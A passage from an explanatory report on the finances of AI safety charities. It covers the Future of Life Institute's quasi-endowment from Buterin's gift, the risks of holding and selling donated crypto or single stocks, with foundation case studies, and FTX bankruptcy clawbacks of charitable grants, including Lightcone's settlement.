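The gift also made the institute a large funder. In 2024 it gave $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, along with smaller grants to university and policy groups. Unlike the institute, these recipients have to worry about whether their funders, including the institute, will renew their grants.

### Which kind of endowment it is

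The institute used to say that it covered its deficits "out of our endowment". Its newer phrase, "funds functioning as an endowment", is an accounting term for a quasi-endowment. The newer phrase is more accurate because Buterin didn't require anyone to preserve his gift, so it is clearly not a true endowment.

The tax returns complicate even the weaker claim. Charities must report on Form 990 whether they hold donor-restricted endowments or quasi-endowments, either directly or through a related organization. The institute reported none for 2024, and Lightcone reported none for 2022. Lightcone also reported that all of its net assets were subject to donor restrictions, which doesn't fit a quasi-endowment, because quasi-endowments consist of unrestricted money. Buterin's gift was unconditional, so any restriction probably came from the institute when it passed the money on. Lightcone's answers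 could both be correct if the institute limited the money to a purpose but didn't require Lightcone to preserve it, which would make it a restricted gift but not an endowment.

Lightcone doesn't seem to spend like an endowment either. Endowments usually spend 3 to 5 percent of their assets a year, but the $45.2 million Lightcone gave the institute in 2025 was 31 percent of Lightcone's assets at the end of 2022, or 26 percent if the $174.4 million listed on Kindora is a more recent balance. At 4 percent, Lightcone's 2022 assets would have supported annual spending of $5.9 million, less than a third of what the institute spent on its own work and running costs in 2025, excluding grants.

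A true endowment would have been possible only at the start. If Buterin had required the institute to keep the whole $537 million it had at the end of 2021, a 4 percent payout would have been $21.5 million a year, enough to cover the institute's own costs in 2025 and leave about $2 million for grants. After the investment losses of 2022, the payout would have fallen to about $15 million a year. Even one of the largest gifts in the history of AI safety was therefore barely enough to endow one organization of this size. Because the institute was free to spend the capital, it could grow quickly and give far more to other groups.

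"A spendable reserve held by a related charity" would describe the money more exactly than any of the standard terms, of which quasi-endowment is the closest. The reserve protects the institute for as long as it lasts and the boards remain aligned. However, the institute may have no legal right to the money. In its 2022 return, Lightcone named the Future of Life Foundation as the only charity it supports, and justified giving money elsewhere by saying that this served the foundation's mission. If new directors at Lightcone fell out with those at the institute, the institute might have to apply for the money like any other grantee.

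## Gifts of cryptocurrency and single stocks

Instead of cash, large donors often give the asset that made them rich, usually shares in one company or a single cryptocurrency. Such a gift can be valued in three ways. The quoted value is the number of units multiplied by the market price on the day. The realizable value is what the charity would get by selling them. The third measure is the yearly spending the gift can support, which depends on the sale proceeds and on what the charity owns after the sale. The Future of Life Institute's tokens had a quoted value of $665.8 million and sold for about $542 million, which would support spending of about $22 million a year at a 4 percent payout.

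### Price impact

A quoted price is normally the price of the latest trade, which may have been tiny. A charity that wants to sell a large holding has to find buyers for all of it. Exchanges keep a list of standing offers, the order book, and a market's depth is the amount that buyers will take near the current price. Suppose a charity owns one million tokens quoted at $1, and the order book contains these offers:

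| Price offered | Tokens wanted | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 100,000 | $100,000 |
| $0.95 | 200,000 | $190,000 |
| $0.85 | 300,000 | $255,000 |
| $0.70 | 400,000 | $280,000 |

If the charity sells everything at once, it gets $825,000, and the last tokens sell for 70 cents. The fall from $1 to 70 cents is the price impact of the sale. A charity with only 100,000 tokens would have received the full price, so the discount depends on how large the holding is compared with the market's depth.

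The price can also fall before the charity sells. In May 2021 Buterin gave more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins, along with other tokens, to a relief fund for India's Covid crisis. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) reported in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* that the gift had a quoted value of about $1.2 billion. The coin's price dropped 33 percent after the donation, while the fund still held tokens that it valued at over $1 billion.

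The coin's anonymous founder had given Buterin half of all the coins and written that Shiba "will grow and survive" as long as he didn't sell them. Traders therefore had reason to assume he would never sell them, until he gave some to a charity that needed cash. Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, said the market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion coins and that the charity should sell slowly.

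Shares in a large company are much easier to sell. On November 13, 2025, the Lilly Endowment, an American foundation, sold about $48 million of stock in the drug company Eli Lilly in a series of small trades, according to a regulatory filing reproduced in PortfolioSavvy's *LILLY ENDOWMENT INC* (2025).

### Volatility and spending

A charity that keeps a volatile asset faces a different cost, because losses do more damage to compound growth than equal gains can repair. After a fall of 50 percent, a fund needs a gain of 100 percent to get back to where it started. If *μ* is the average yearly return and *σ* its standard deviation, the compound growth rate *g* is roughly

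*g ≈ μ − σ²/2*

The second term is half the variance. A diversified fund that gains 25 percent one year and loses 5 percent the next has an average annual return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 15 percent. A single stock that gains 60 percent and then loses 40 percent has the same average return, but a standard deviation of 50 percent. The formula gives annual growth of 8.9 percent for the fund and −2.5 percent for the stock, close to the true figures of 9.0 and −2.0 percent. If each pattern repeats for twenty years, $100 million becomes $558 million in the fund and $66 million in the stock.

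In the sustainable payout formula, *p = r − f − i*, *r* must therefore be the compound return. The stock's sustainable payout is zero, even though its average return of 10 percent appears to support generous spending. Its owner also can't count on a higher average return as compensation for the risk. In standard finance theory, investors earn extra only for bearing risks that they can't diversify away, and most of a single company's risk can be diversified away.

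Fixed spending makes the timing of losses important too. Suppose two charities each have $250 million and spend $10 million at the end of every year, an apparently safe 4 percent. Over ten years, each fund gains 15 percent in every year but one, when it loses 80 percent. The first charity has this loss in the first year and the second has it in the last. Both funds have an average return of 5.5 percent, and without spending both would finish with $176 million.

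| End of year | Fund with early fall | Fund with late fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | $278 million |
| 3 | $31 million | $345 million |
| 5 | $20 million | $435 million |
| 7 | $5 million | $554 million |
| 8 | Exhausted | $627 million |
| 10 | Exhausted | $132 million |

After the early fall, the same $10 million budget is a fifth of the remaining $50 million, and even 15 percent growth wouldn't replace what the charity spends. The charity could survive by returning to a 4 percent payout, but its budget would then be $2 million. Smoothing would only delay the cut, so an organization that spends mostly on salaries would eventually have to dismiss most of its staff.

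### How often single stocks do well

Holding a single stock is risky even over the long run, because most stocks do poorly. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* (2018), by the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder, examined the lifetime returns of US common stocks since 1926 and found that most earned less than one-month Treasury bills, which are about as safe as cash. Four in seven did, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Depressed enough yet?* (2019). The best-performing 4 percent of companies accounted for the US market's entire net gain, while the rest collectively only matched Treasury bills.

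Bessembinder has since extended the data to the end of 2025. Hedge Fund Alpha reports that the average lifetime return across 29,754 stocks was 30,621 percent and the median was −6.87 percent. A stock can lose no more than 100 percent but can gain many thousands of percent, so a few winners raise the average far above the median. An investor who owns one stock probably misses the winners that an investor in the whole market is sure to own.

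These odds may be too pessimistic for a charity, because the count of four in seven includes many small companies that failed, while a donor with a fortune to give usually owns shares in a company that has already succeeded. The company's past growth is still a poor reason to expect its shares to beat the market in the future, because buyers know about that growth and the share price already reflects it.

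### Four foundations and their founders' companies

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation got its wealth from the computer company Hewlett-Packard. In 2000 it had about $15 billion and was second in size only to the Gates Foundation. By September 2002 it had $3.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HP Charity to Cut Staff, Slash Grants* (2002). More than 70 percent of its endowment was in Hewlett-Packard stock, which had fallen from above $68 to $12.94, and another 15 percent was in Agilent, a Hewlett-Packard spinoff. Other foundations lost much less. The median loss in surveys of large foundations was 10 percent in 2001, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Assets Sag* (2002), and 9 percent in 2002.

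Even after most of the fall, the foundation could still have avoided large losses by selling. In December 2001 it owned nearly 10 percent of Hewlett-Packard and announced that it would probably vote against the company's merger with Compaq. CNN/Money's *HP shareholder nixes Compaq merger* (2001) reported that the shares rose 6.3 percent to $25 that evening. Nine months later they were worth about half as much. However, selling such a large stake would have lowered the price, and the rise after its announcement suggests that traders watched the foundation closely.

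The Packard Foundation cut its yearly giving from $450 million to $250 million and planned to give about $200 million the year after, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Belt Tightening at Two Foundations Puts the Squeeze on Charities*. It also said it would cut up to half of its 160 staff. The number of grants it made fell from 1,510 in 2001 to 874 in 2002, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses*. Its grantees shared in the losses from Hewlett-Packard stock, though they had not chosen that investment. A safety group that relies on a foundation with one large stock holding has the same exposure, however well it invests its own reserves.

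The Lilly Endowment took the same kind of risk and did very well. J.K. Lilly Sr. and his two sons created it in 1937 with gifts of stock in Eli Lilly, the family's drug company. Its Lilly shares were worth $29.7 billion at the end of 2021, according to Lilly Endowment's *Annual Report 2022* (2023). Demand for the company's diabetes and weight-loss drugs then drove up the share price. Bloomberg's *Lilly Endowment Hits $80 Billion, Topping Gates as Largest in US* (2025) reported that by the end of 2024 the endowment had overtaken the Gates Foundation as the largest private foundation in the United States. At the end of 2025, Lilly shares made up $99.1 billion of its $105.9 billion in total assets, according to Lilly Endowment's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

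If Lilly Endowment had sold every Lilly share at the end of 2021 and earned 15 percent a year on the proceeds, it would have had about $52 billion four years later, before paying any grants. It kept most of its shares, ended up with nearly twice that amount, and paid $3.85 billion in grants in 2025. No donor restriction applied to its assets, so the board was free to sell. A rule that always required diversification would have left tens of billions of dollars less for its grantees.

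However, the endowment can bear the risk better than most charities. Its own program and operating support cost about $26 million in 2025, less than 1 percent of the grants it approved, so it could cut spending sharply without laying off many people. It also had $6.8 billion outside Lilly stock, enough to pay grants at the 2025 rate for about 21 months. It still needs to sell shares regularly, because its dividends came to only $634 million, far less than its grants. In the first quarter of 2026, its Lilly holding lost $14.6 billion in value, nearly four times its grants for the whole previous year. The holding had recovered to $104.2 billion by the third quarter, according to HoldingsIntel's *Lilly Endowment Inc*.

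The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, did sell shares in its founder's drug company. The company was the trust's only asset for half a century after the founder, Sir Henry Wellcome, died in 1936, according to The Independent's *Charity and company move along diverging routes*. The trust sold 21 percent of the company in the mid-1980s. To sell more, it had to settle how to interpret Wellcome's will and ask the High Court for a general power to sell. In May 1992 the court allowed it to reduce its stake from 73.6 to 25 percent, according to The Pharma Letter's *WELLCOME SELL-OFF SANCTIONED* (1992).

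That July it raised £2.3 billion in a share sale, according to Wellcome Collection. To find enough buyers, it had offered shares in Britain, the United States, Japan and several European countries. In 1995 the trust sold most of its remaining shares to the rival company Glaxo. The drug company's board opposed the takeover, Bagley and Khanna (1995) note in *The Sale of Wellcome plc (A)*, so the trust had to put its charitable interests ahead of the directors' wishes. The sale left it with £6.8 billion, Wilkie (1995) reported in *A Wellcome injection of funds*. Wellcome now puts its portfolio at around £38 billion and credits the sale with giving it financial independence. It might have had more or less if it had kept its shares, but its grants no longer depend on one company's drugs.

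The Danish Novo Nordisk Foundation has to keep control of the drug company Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic and Wegovy. The foundation's investment company, Novo Holdings, owns just over a quarter of the share capital but has more than 70 percent of the votes, because it holds unlisted A shares that carry ten times the votes of the listed B shares. The foundation's *Articles of Association* prohibit selling the A shares. The foundation may give up control only in narrow circumstances, such as a merger needed to keep the business competitive, and only with the consent of the Danish foundation authority. Its first purpose is to provide a stable basis for the companies it controls, so ownership is part of its mission as well as an investment.

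Novo Nordisk's shares fell from more than 1,000 kroner in June 2024 to about 300 in February 2026, according to cash.ch's *Preisdruck*. Over 2025, Novo Holdings' assets shrank from 1,060 billion kroner to 694 billion (about $107 billion) (Novo Holdings, 2026). The foundation couldn't raise even the lower amount by selling, because it includes A shares that the foundation may not sell. Novo Holdings' *2025 Performance Report* (2026) values these at the market price of the B shares.

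Yet the Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded a record 10.9 billion kroner in grants in 2025 and expected to award about 11.9 billion in 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It could do this because its grants came to only about 1.6 percent of Novo Holdings' assets, and because Novo Nordisk's dividends didn't fall with its share price. Novo Holdings also had a diversified portfolio that grew during the year. An American private foundation must distribute about 5 percent of its assets a year, so it couldn't protect itself by spending so little.

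Controlling Novo Nordisk also took up the foundation's attention. The foundation's chair became the company's chair as well in November 2025, after several directors stepped down in a disagreement over the board's composition. The foundation acknowledges that holding both posts conflicts with its governance principles, and says the arrangement will last no more than two or three years.

### Selling, hedging or keeping the asset

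For a listed stock with a deep market, an immediate sale usually costs little and removes the risk of holding a single stock. A founder who sells shares may owe a large capital gains tax, but a US public charity generally pays none when it sells donated shares, and a private foundation pays 1.39 percent of its net investment income. The Lilly Endowment, for example, had a current tax for 2025 of $71 million on $5.1 billion of dividends, interest and realized gains. The donor's terms, a lack of buyers for shares in a private company, and lock-ups are more serious obstacles for the charity than tax. Lock-ups bar early shareholders from selling for a period after a company lists, often six months.

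Selling on a schedule can reduce price impact in a thin market. If the charity in the order-book example sells 100,000 tokens a month and buyers return at $1 each time, it gets $1 million over ten months instead of $825,000. But if the price drops by 5 percent each month, it gets only about $803,000. Buyers who know that more sales are coming may also lower their offers. A slower schedule makes the charity more dependent on the asset's future price.

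A charity that isn't free to sell yet can hedge by buying a put option, which gives it the right to sell at a fixed price until a certain date. For a stock with a volatility of 50 percent and no dividends, at an interest rate of 4 percent, insuring against any loss for a year costs about 17 percent of the stock's value under the standard pricing formula. That is more than four years of spending at a 4 percent payout. Insuring only against losses beyond 30 percent costs about 5 percent. A charity can lower the cost by selling some of its possible gains. But lock-up agreements often forbid hedging, and small cryptocurrencies may have no options market.

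Keeping the asset makes most sense when the charity can easily cut its spending, has other reserves, or exists partly to own the company. Even then, US law generally bars a private foundation and its insiders from holding more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock between them, though the foundation normally has five years to sell any excess it receives as a gift.

The uniform act UPMIFA requires a charity to decide within a reasonable time whether to keep or sell donated property. The charity must also diversify unless it reasonably determines that, because of special circumstances, the fund's purposes are better served without diversification. Unlike the act's spending rules, these duties also cover quasi-endowments. Trustees may consider an asset's special relationship to the charity's purposes, which could justify a holding like Novo Nordisk's. The hope that the price will keep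 rising is a much weaker reason. A useful test is whether the board would spend the same amount of cash on the asset if the charity didn't already own it.

The trustees' duty is to the charity, not to other investors in the asset. The Indian relief fund publicly promised to look for ways to use its gift "without harming retail investors" in Shiba Inu. Selling slowly could help both patients and investors by supporting the price, but if their interests had conflicted, the fund's duty would have been to the patients. A board can avoid some of the pressure from the asset's supporters to delay sales by adopting a sale schedule, with written conditions for changing it, as soon as the gift arrives.

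## What makes a gift irrevocable, and when creditors can take it back

Selling donated shares or tokens protects a charity from a fall in their price, but the charity may still have to give the money back. An irrevocable gift is a completed transfer that the donor has no right to take back. If the donor goes bankrupt, however, its creditors may be able to reclaim the gift. They never agreed to it, so calling it irrevocable in the paperwork doesn't bind them. AI safety groups learned this after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had given away large sums, and the managers who took over the company asked charities to return the money.

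### Gifts and promises

Under American law, a gift is complete once the donor has delivered the property, intending to give it away immediately, and the charity has accepted it. Money in the charity's bank account counts as delivered, and so do tokens in a wallet that only the charity controls. Once the gift is complete, a donor who regrets it can't take it back, though donors sometimes sue over how a charity uses a restricted gift.

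A pledge is a promise to give later, and courts often enforce charitable pledges. In 1921 Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College $5,000 from her estate. She paid $1,000 of it early and later withdrew the promise, but after her death New York's highest court ruled that her estate owed the college the rest. Few charities want to sue over a pledge, because suing a donor makes it harder to attract others.

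A conditional grant becomes payable only if a condition is met, such as the charity raising matching funds. With an instalment grant, each payment is a completed gift, but the rest is still a promise, often with conditions attached. That is why the donors behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund could refuse to pay the remainder of a grant in October 2026.

With a donor-advised fund, the completed gift is the one to the sponsoring charity, not the grants that the account holder later recommends.

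| Arrangement | What the charity has | What the donor can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Completed gift | The property | Nothing |
| Pledge | A promise that a court may enforce | Payment, unless the charity sues |
| Conditional grant | A right to the money if it meets the condition | Payment, if it doesn't |
| Instalment grant | The payments so far | Later payments, as far as the agreement allows |
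| Advice on a donor-advised fund | Nothing until the sponsor pays | Future recommendations |

A bankruptcy can threaten both promised and completed gifts. FTX's grantmaking arm, the Future Fund, had been running for nine months when its staff resigned on the day of the bankruptcy. Some university researchers never got the money the fund had promised them, while others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters' reporting (2023). Even an enforceable pledge would have been worth little, because its holder would have had to wait with the other creditors, and bankruptcy law lets an insolvent company's estate cancel promises for which the company got nothing in return.

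### How an estate undoes a gift

A bankrupt company's assets and legal claims form an estate, and a trustee or new managers collect what they can for the creditors. Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets them cancel fraudulent transfers the company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy. Despite the name, a fraudulent transfer can be a gift from an honest donor.

A gift is actual fraud if the donor made it intending to hinder, delay or cheat creditors. Donors rarely admit this intent, but many courts presume it when the donor was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

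Constructive fraud requires no bad intent. The estate usually has to show that the donor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and that the donor was insolvent at the time or became insolvent because of the transfer. A gift always meets the first condition, so the dispute is mostly about insolvency. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel (2012) noted in a case about donations to a church that the estate must prove insolvency. Business Law Today has warned that an economic downturn could expose more charities to these claims.

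The estate can often reach back more than two years, because section 544 lets it use any state law that one of the donor's actual creditors could have used. Most states allow four years, sometimes longer if the fraud was hard to discover. Vitalik Buterin gave his tokens to the Future of Life Institute in May 2021, so the gift would probably be safe even if he went bankrupt now.

The leading case on charities is *Scholes v. Lehmann* (1995). Michael Douglas had defrauded investors of $30 million in the late 1980s by promising returns of 10 to 20 percent a month. He gave some of the money to five religious charities, which spent it all on missionary work, earthquake relief and other projects. A court-appointed receiver sued the charities, and the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a judgment of $509,000. Judge Richard Posner compared the gifts to stolen money that a thief puts in a church's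 collection plate, and thought nobody would object to the victim recovering it. The charities had accepted the money honestly and no longer had it, but he found nothing in the statute that excused them. He argued that if spending the money were a defence, recipients of doubtful gifts would hurry to spend them.

Posner also reasoned that Douglas's companies were insolvent from the start, because the investors became creditors the moment he cheated them, even though they didn't know it yet. This makes constructive fraud easier to prove against a fraudulent business than against one that failed honestly.

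The law generally lets a recipient who acted in good faith keep as much as it gave in exchange. One of Douglas's investors had put in about $2.5 million in good faith and received almost $300,000 more than that, so he had to return only his profit. The charities had also acted in good faith, but they owed the full amount because they had given nothing in exchange.

### Charities that received the money second-hand

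An estate can also pursue organizations that received the money from the first recipient. Under section 550 of the Bankruptcy Code, a later recipient can keep the money if it gave value, acted in good faith and didn't know the original transfer was voidable. A research group that promised specific work in return for a re-grant might argue that it gave value. A supporting organization that receives a charity's capital and gives nothing in return has a much weaker argument, so moving an endowment into one probably wouldn't protect it from the original donor's creditors.

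The FTX estate mostly left such re-grantees alone. When it asked the court to approve a settlement with the charity Effective Ventures, it acknowledged that suing many small re-grantees would cost more than it was worth, and that some might have extra defences. These details come from a commenter in a thread started by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. A charity that re-grants money therefore can't assume that its grantees will contribute if it has to repay creditors.

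The estate also generally has only two years from the start of the bankruptcy case to sue, unless the recipient agrees in writing to extend the deadline. FTX's deadline fell in November 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that FTX filed 23 suits on the Friday before, against targets that included an investment firm and political groups. American charities that had neither signed an extension nor been sued by the deadline were probably safe. Recipients in other countries may face longer time limits under their own laws.

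### The exception for charitable gifts

Three years after *Scholes*, Congress gave charities some protection through the *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998*. One reason was the hardship to churches, which had often spent donations by the time a trustee asked for them, according to Church Law & Tax's *Can Bankruptcy Courts Recover Charitable Contributions?* The Act exempts a gift from claims of constructive fraud if it is no more than 15 percent of the donor's gross income for that year. A larger gift can also qualify if it fits the donor's past giving, as the lawyers Payne and St. Amand explain. The Act also stops an estate from using state law to get around the exception.

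Courts disagree about how much the estate can recover when a gift exceeds the limit. Suppose a donor with an income of $1 million and no history of such gifts gives $200,000. The appellate panel in the church case would let the estate recover only the $50,000 above 15 percent, according to a summary in Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *In re McGough*. Some courts have let the estate recover the whole gift, so a charity can't count on keeping the first $150,000.

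The exception covers only gifts by natural persons, not companies. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the gift must also be cash or a financial instrument; real estate, for example, doesn't qualify. The Act predates cryptocurrency, and it isn't obvious that a gift of tokens would count. The exception also doesn't apply to actual fraud.

FTX's donations often came from companies, which the exception doesn't cover. Habryka has argued that Congress should have included foundations and corporations. A commenter replied that this wouldn't have helped recipients of FTX's money, because the estate could still have alleged actual fraud. It is also hard to define 15 percent of a company's income, since a supermarket chain has huge revenue and small profits, and FTX reported large losses on its taxes. The commenter also pointed out that a charity at least gets some work out of a donation,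 while the donor's victims get nothing.

Minnesota instead shortened the period for recovering gifts to charities, from six years to two, in 2012. Many local charities had taken donations from Tom Petters, a Minnesota businessman whose Ponzi scheme of about $3.65 billion collapsed in 2008. The change helps charities keep older gifts, but section 548 still applies to gifts made shortly before the donor's bankruptcy, such as FTX's grants to Lightcone Infrastructure, which all arrived in the last eight months before FTX went bankrupt. A very short limit could also encourage the owners of a failing company to give its money to their favourite causes.

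### What FTX's estate recovered

The estate listed more than 1,200 charitable donations. It pursued the largest first and worked down the list, but left the smallest alone because recovering them would have cost too much. By the time a court-appointed examiner reported in 2024, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them.

Effective Ventures, the umbrella organization for several effective altruism projects, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, paid $26,786,503 of this. Its American charity returned about $22.5 million and its British charity about $4.2 million, which was everything they had received from FTX in 2022. In return, the estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million that FTX had given the American charity in 2018 and 2019. Most of that was probably beyond the four-year limit, and FTX's insolvency would have been harder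 to prove for those years.

Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University had promised to return all its FTX gifts, which totaled about $5.5 million according to one of the estate's lawsuits. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had a grant of $1.25 million. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if not legally, and set it aside. It returned the grant in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. It said the decision was unusually easy because it hadn't spent most of the money and other supporters were willing to fill the gap.

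The FTX estate sometimes started by asking for information. In October 2023 it sought to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, about at least $6.5 million that FTX had transferred to the center in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that the estate wanted details of the payments and any contracts. The estate did not claim in this request that the center had to return the money.

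A bankruptcy estate can sue over a grant even after the recipient has spent the money. Lightcone Infrastructure, then a project of a training nonprofit called the Center for Applied Rationality, received about $4 million from FTX in 2022 and had spent or committed nearly all of it before the bankruptcy. According to Habryka, Lightcone offered the estate roughly $700,000 to $900,000, a large share of its assets, and the estate refused without making a counteroffer. In May 2024 the estate sued both organizations and a related property company, according to the docket of *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware.

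The two sides also disagreed about FTX's $1 million deposit on a hotel. The estate wanted the money and described it as an unpaid loan, but Habryka said it was still with the company handling the sale and had never belonged to Lightcone Infrastructure. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, the estate also complained that the Center for Applied Rationality had ignored its messages for months. Habryka confirmed that some messages had gone unanswered on lawyers' advice, which he later considered "kind of a mistake".

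The case ended in a settlement of $1.7 million, a little over 40 percent of the grants. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka (2024) puts legal fees at another 15 percent, or about $600,000. He also spent most of his energy on the dispute for a year.

### Who bore the cost

Other philanthropists initially provided much of the money. Effective Ventures said its payment came from FTX's own money or from funds whose original donors had agreed to this use, and that none of its projects had to contribute more.

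Jaan Tallinn and the parent organization of the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided the $1.7 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, mostly as an advance. Tallinn said he would pay only half of the donations that the fund's advisers recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half reached $1.29 million. If it does, the funders will have contributed $410,000, and Lightcone will have covered the rest through the withheld donations. Including its legal fees, Lightcone's share comes to about $1.9 million.

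The settlement also made Lightcone Infrastructure more dependent on a single funder. FTX was gone and Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Lightcone for unrelated reasons, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund was the only one of its three main funders left. Half of that fund's support would now go toward repaying the advance. Lightcone had already cut its spending from about $8 million a year to $3 million, and it appealed to the public for help.

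The estate was recovering money for FTX's customers. In October 2024 it won court approval to repay them in full, according to Fortune (2024), but "in full" meant the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy, when bitcoin was worth about $17,000. By February 2025 bitcoin was trading at $96,000, Fortune (2025) reported, so a customer who had owned one bitcoin would get about 18 percent of its new value, before any interest. The charities' money was a small part of the recovery. The estate raised more than $880 million by selling its shares in Anthropic in March 2024, over twelve times what it had collected from nonprofits without litigation.

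### A gift of $5 million

Suppose a donor gives an AI safety group $5 million in cash and goes bankrupt a year later, when the group has $1 million of it left. How much the group owes depends on the donor, not on how much of the gift the group has spent. The table assumes the donor had no history of similar gifts.

| Donor | What the estate can demand |
|---|---|
| Insolvent company | $5 million |
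| Company that was financially sound before and after the gift, with no intent to defraud | Nothing |
| Insolvent person with an income of $40 million, with no intent to defraud | Nothing, because the gift is 12.5 percent of income |
| Insolvent person with an income of $20 million, with no intent to defraud | $2 million or $5 million, depending on the court |
| Any donor who made the gift to defraud creditors | $5 million |

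If the donor was an insolvent company, the group has to find $4 million elsewhere. If it also has $2 million in savings besides the $1 million it already holds, it has $3 million in total. A lawsuit would cost each side $600,000, and both sides think the estate has an 80 percent chance of winning. If the group fights, it will have $2.4 million left after legal fees and an 80 percent chance of losing that too. It would keep $480,000 on average, so it is better off settling for anything up to about $2.5 million.

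The estate can't collect more than the group owns. If it sues, it can expect about $1.3 million, which is 80 percent of $2.4 million minus its own fees. The estate and the group would therefore both do better with a settlement between $1.3 million and $2.5 million than with a lawsuit.

If the group had $10 million of spendable savings instead of $2 million, it could pay the whole judgment. The estate could then expect $3.4 million from suing, and the group would lose an average of $4.6 million by fighting, so the settlement range would rise to between those two amounts. A group with a large unrestricted endowment can survive a clawback more easily, but it will probably have to pay back more.

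### What a recipient can do

Posner's view that charities can hardly screen their donors holds for a church with thousands of small donations, but an AI safety group with a few donors giving millions can at least ask each of them some questions. The most useful question is which legal entity will send the money and where that entity got it. In the suit against the Center for Applied Rationality, the plaintiffs included several companies in the FTX group, while FTX's foundation was a defendant. Money that a foundation has held for years is much safer than money that a young company is paying on its foundation's behalf. Asking takes a few hours of staff time, though a request for audited accounts may put some donors off. Screening also has limits, since professional investors with far more access to FTX than a charity would have missed the fraud.

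A reserve protects a charity even when screening fails. Lightcone Infrastructure's settlement and legal fees came to about 58 percent of its grants. On a $5 million gift, a $3 million reserve would cover a similar outcome, but it would leave only $2 million for research while the reserve is held. If 2 percent of such donors go bankrupt within two years and the charity then has to return everything, the average loss is $100,000 per $5 million gift. An organization with several funders might reasonably accept this risk, but one that would have to close after a clawback has more reason to keep a reserve, at least for gifts from new or unaudited companies.

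A stricter version of the same idea is for the charity to invest the whole gift safely and leave it untouched for two years, or for four if it also wants to outlast the time limits in most state laws. Interest offsets some or all of inflation, so the main drawback is the delay, and research on current AI systems may be worth much less four years later.

An endowment has much of this protection built in. If the group in the example had invested the $5 million and spent 4 percent of it, it would still have at least $4.8 million after a year, provided markets hadn't fallen. The estate could still take the endowment, but the group would lose future income rather than owe money it had already spent.

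Insurance would be cheaper than any reserve if it were easy to get. Posner noted that an innocent charity should in principle be able to insure against such claims, but he found only limited policies, perhaps just for real estate.

Organizations can also limit the damage by keeping projects in separate legal entities, because when one charity runs many projects, a claim over one project's grant is a claim against the whole charity. After its settlement, Effective Ventures decided to spin off its projects as independent organizations, partly because the events around FTX had made the downsides of centralization clearer. It expected this to take one to two years, and each new organization needed its own board, accounts and operations staff.

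## Donor intent and who can enforce it

In March 2026 Vitalik Buterin publicly distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute, which is still funded mainly by his 2021 gift. He had expected the institute to get $10 to 25 million for the Shiba Inu tokens he gave it, but it got about $500 million, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* He had chosen the institute after it showed him a "comprehensive roadmap" for reducing the risks from biotechnology, nuclear weapons and AI, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. He wrote that it had since turned to cultural and political campaigning about AI.

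Buterin shares the institute's worry about AI but objects to its methods. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* quotes his warning that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" can cause backlashes and produce authoritarian and fragile solutions, such as governments banning open-source AI or backing a single approved company. He would rather support defensive technology, and his recent funding includes about $40 million for secure hardware and related systems.

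According to Buterin, the institute defended itself by saying that the situation had changed since 2021. The institute argued that progress toward artificial general intelligence had made campaigning necessary, and that it had to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies.

### Terms, promises and hopes

Donor intent is what the donor meant the gift to achieve, whether or not it was written into binding terms. The law gives different weight to what a donor wrote, what the charity promised and what the donor merely hoped.

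Donors can reliably bind a charity only by stating a restriction in writing. "To be used only for research on biosecurity" creates a restricted gift, but an expression of hope, such as "I hope you will continue your excellent research on biosecurity", usually doesn't.

A charity's own statements are harder to classify. The uniform act UPMIFA counts a written solicitation as part of a gift's terms, so a charity that appeals for money to build a laboratory can't simply spend it on salaries. But a charity that describes its plans to a donor hasn't necessarily promised to spend that donor's gift on them. A donor's hope doesn't bind the charity if the donor never wrote it down and the charity never agreed to it.

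The roadmap was at most a weak promise. It included AI and apparently didn't rule out campaigning, and Buterin then made his gift without conditions. UPMIFA's rule on solicitations doesn't apply in Pennsylvania, the institute's home state. Buterin's estimate of $10 to 25 million was only an expectation. He could have written that anything above $25 million should go to other charities, but he was in a hurry to give the tokens away because he thought their price was a bubble about to burst.

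A donor can sue over the use of a completed gift only if they have a right of their own, such as a contract, a trust with a specific purpose or a power reserved in the gift. An unconditional gift creates none of these. Buterin could still sue if the institute had lied to get the money, but not if it had described its plans honestly and changed them later. The state could intervene if the institute spent money outside its charitable purposes. Campaigning on AI risk falls within those purposes, although federal tax law limits how much a public charity may lobby.

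This is encouraging for people who want safety organizations to be independent, because the institute didn't have to change course to keep its money. A veto for Buterin wouldn't have been a neutral check, since he has his own program for making AI safe and would have been judging a rival.

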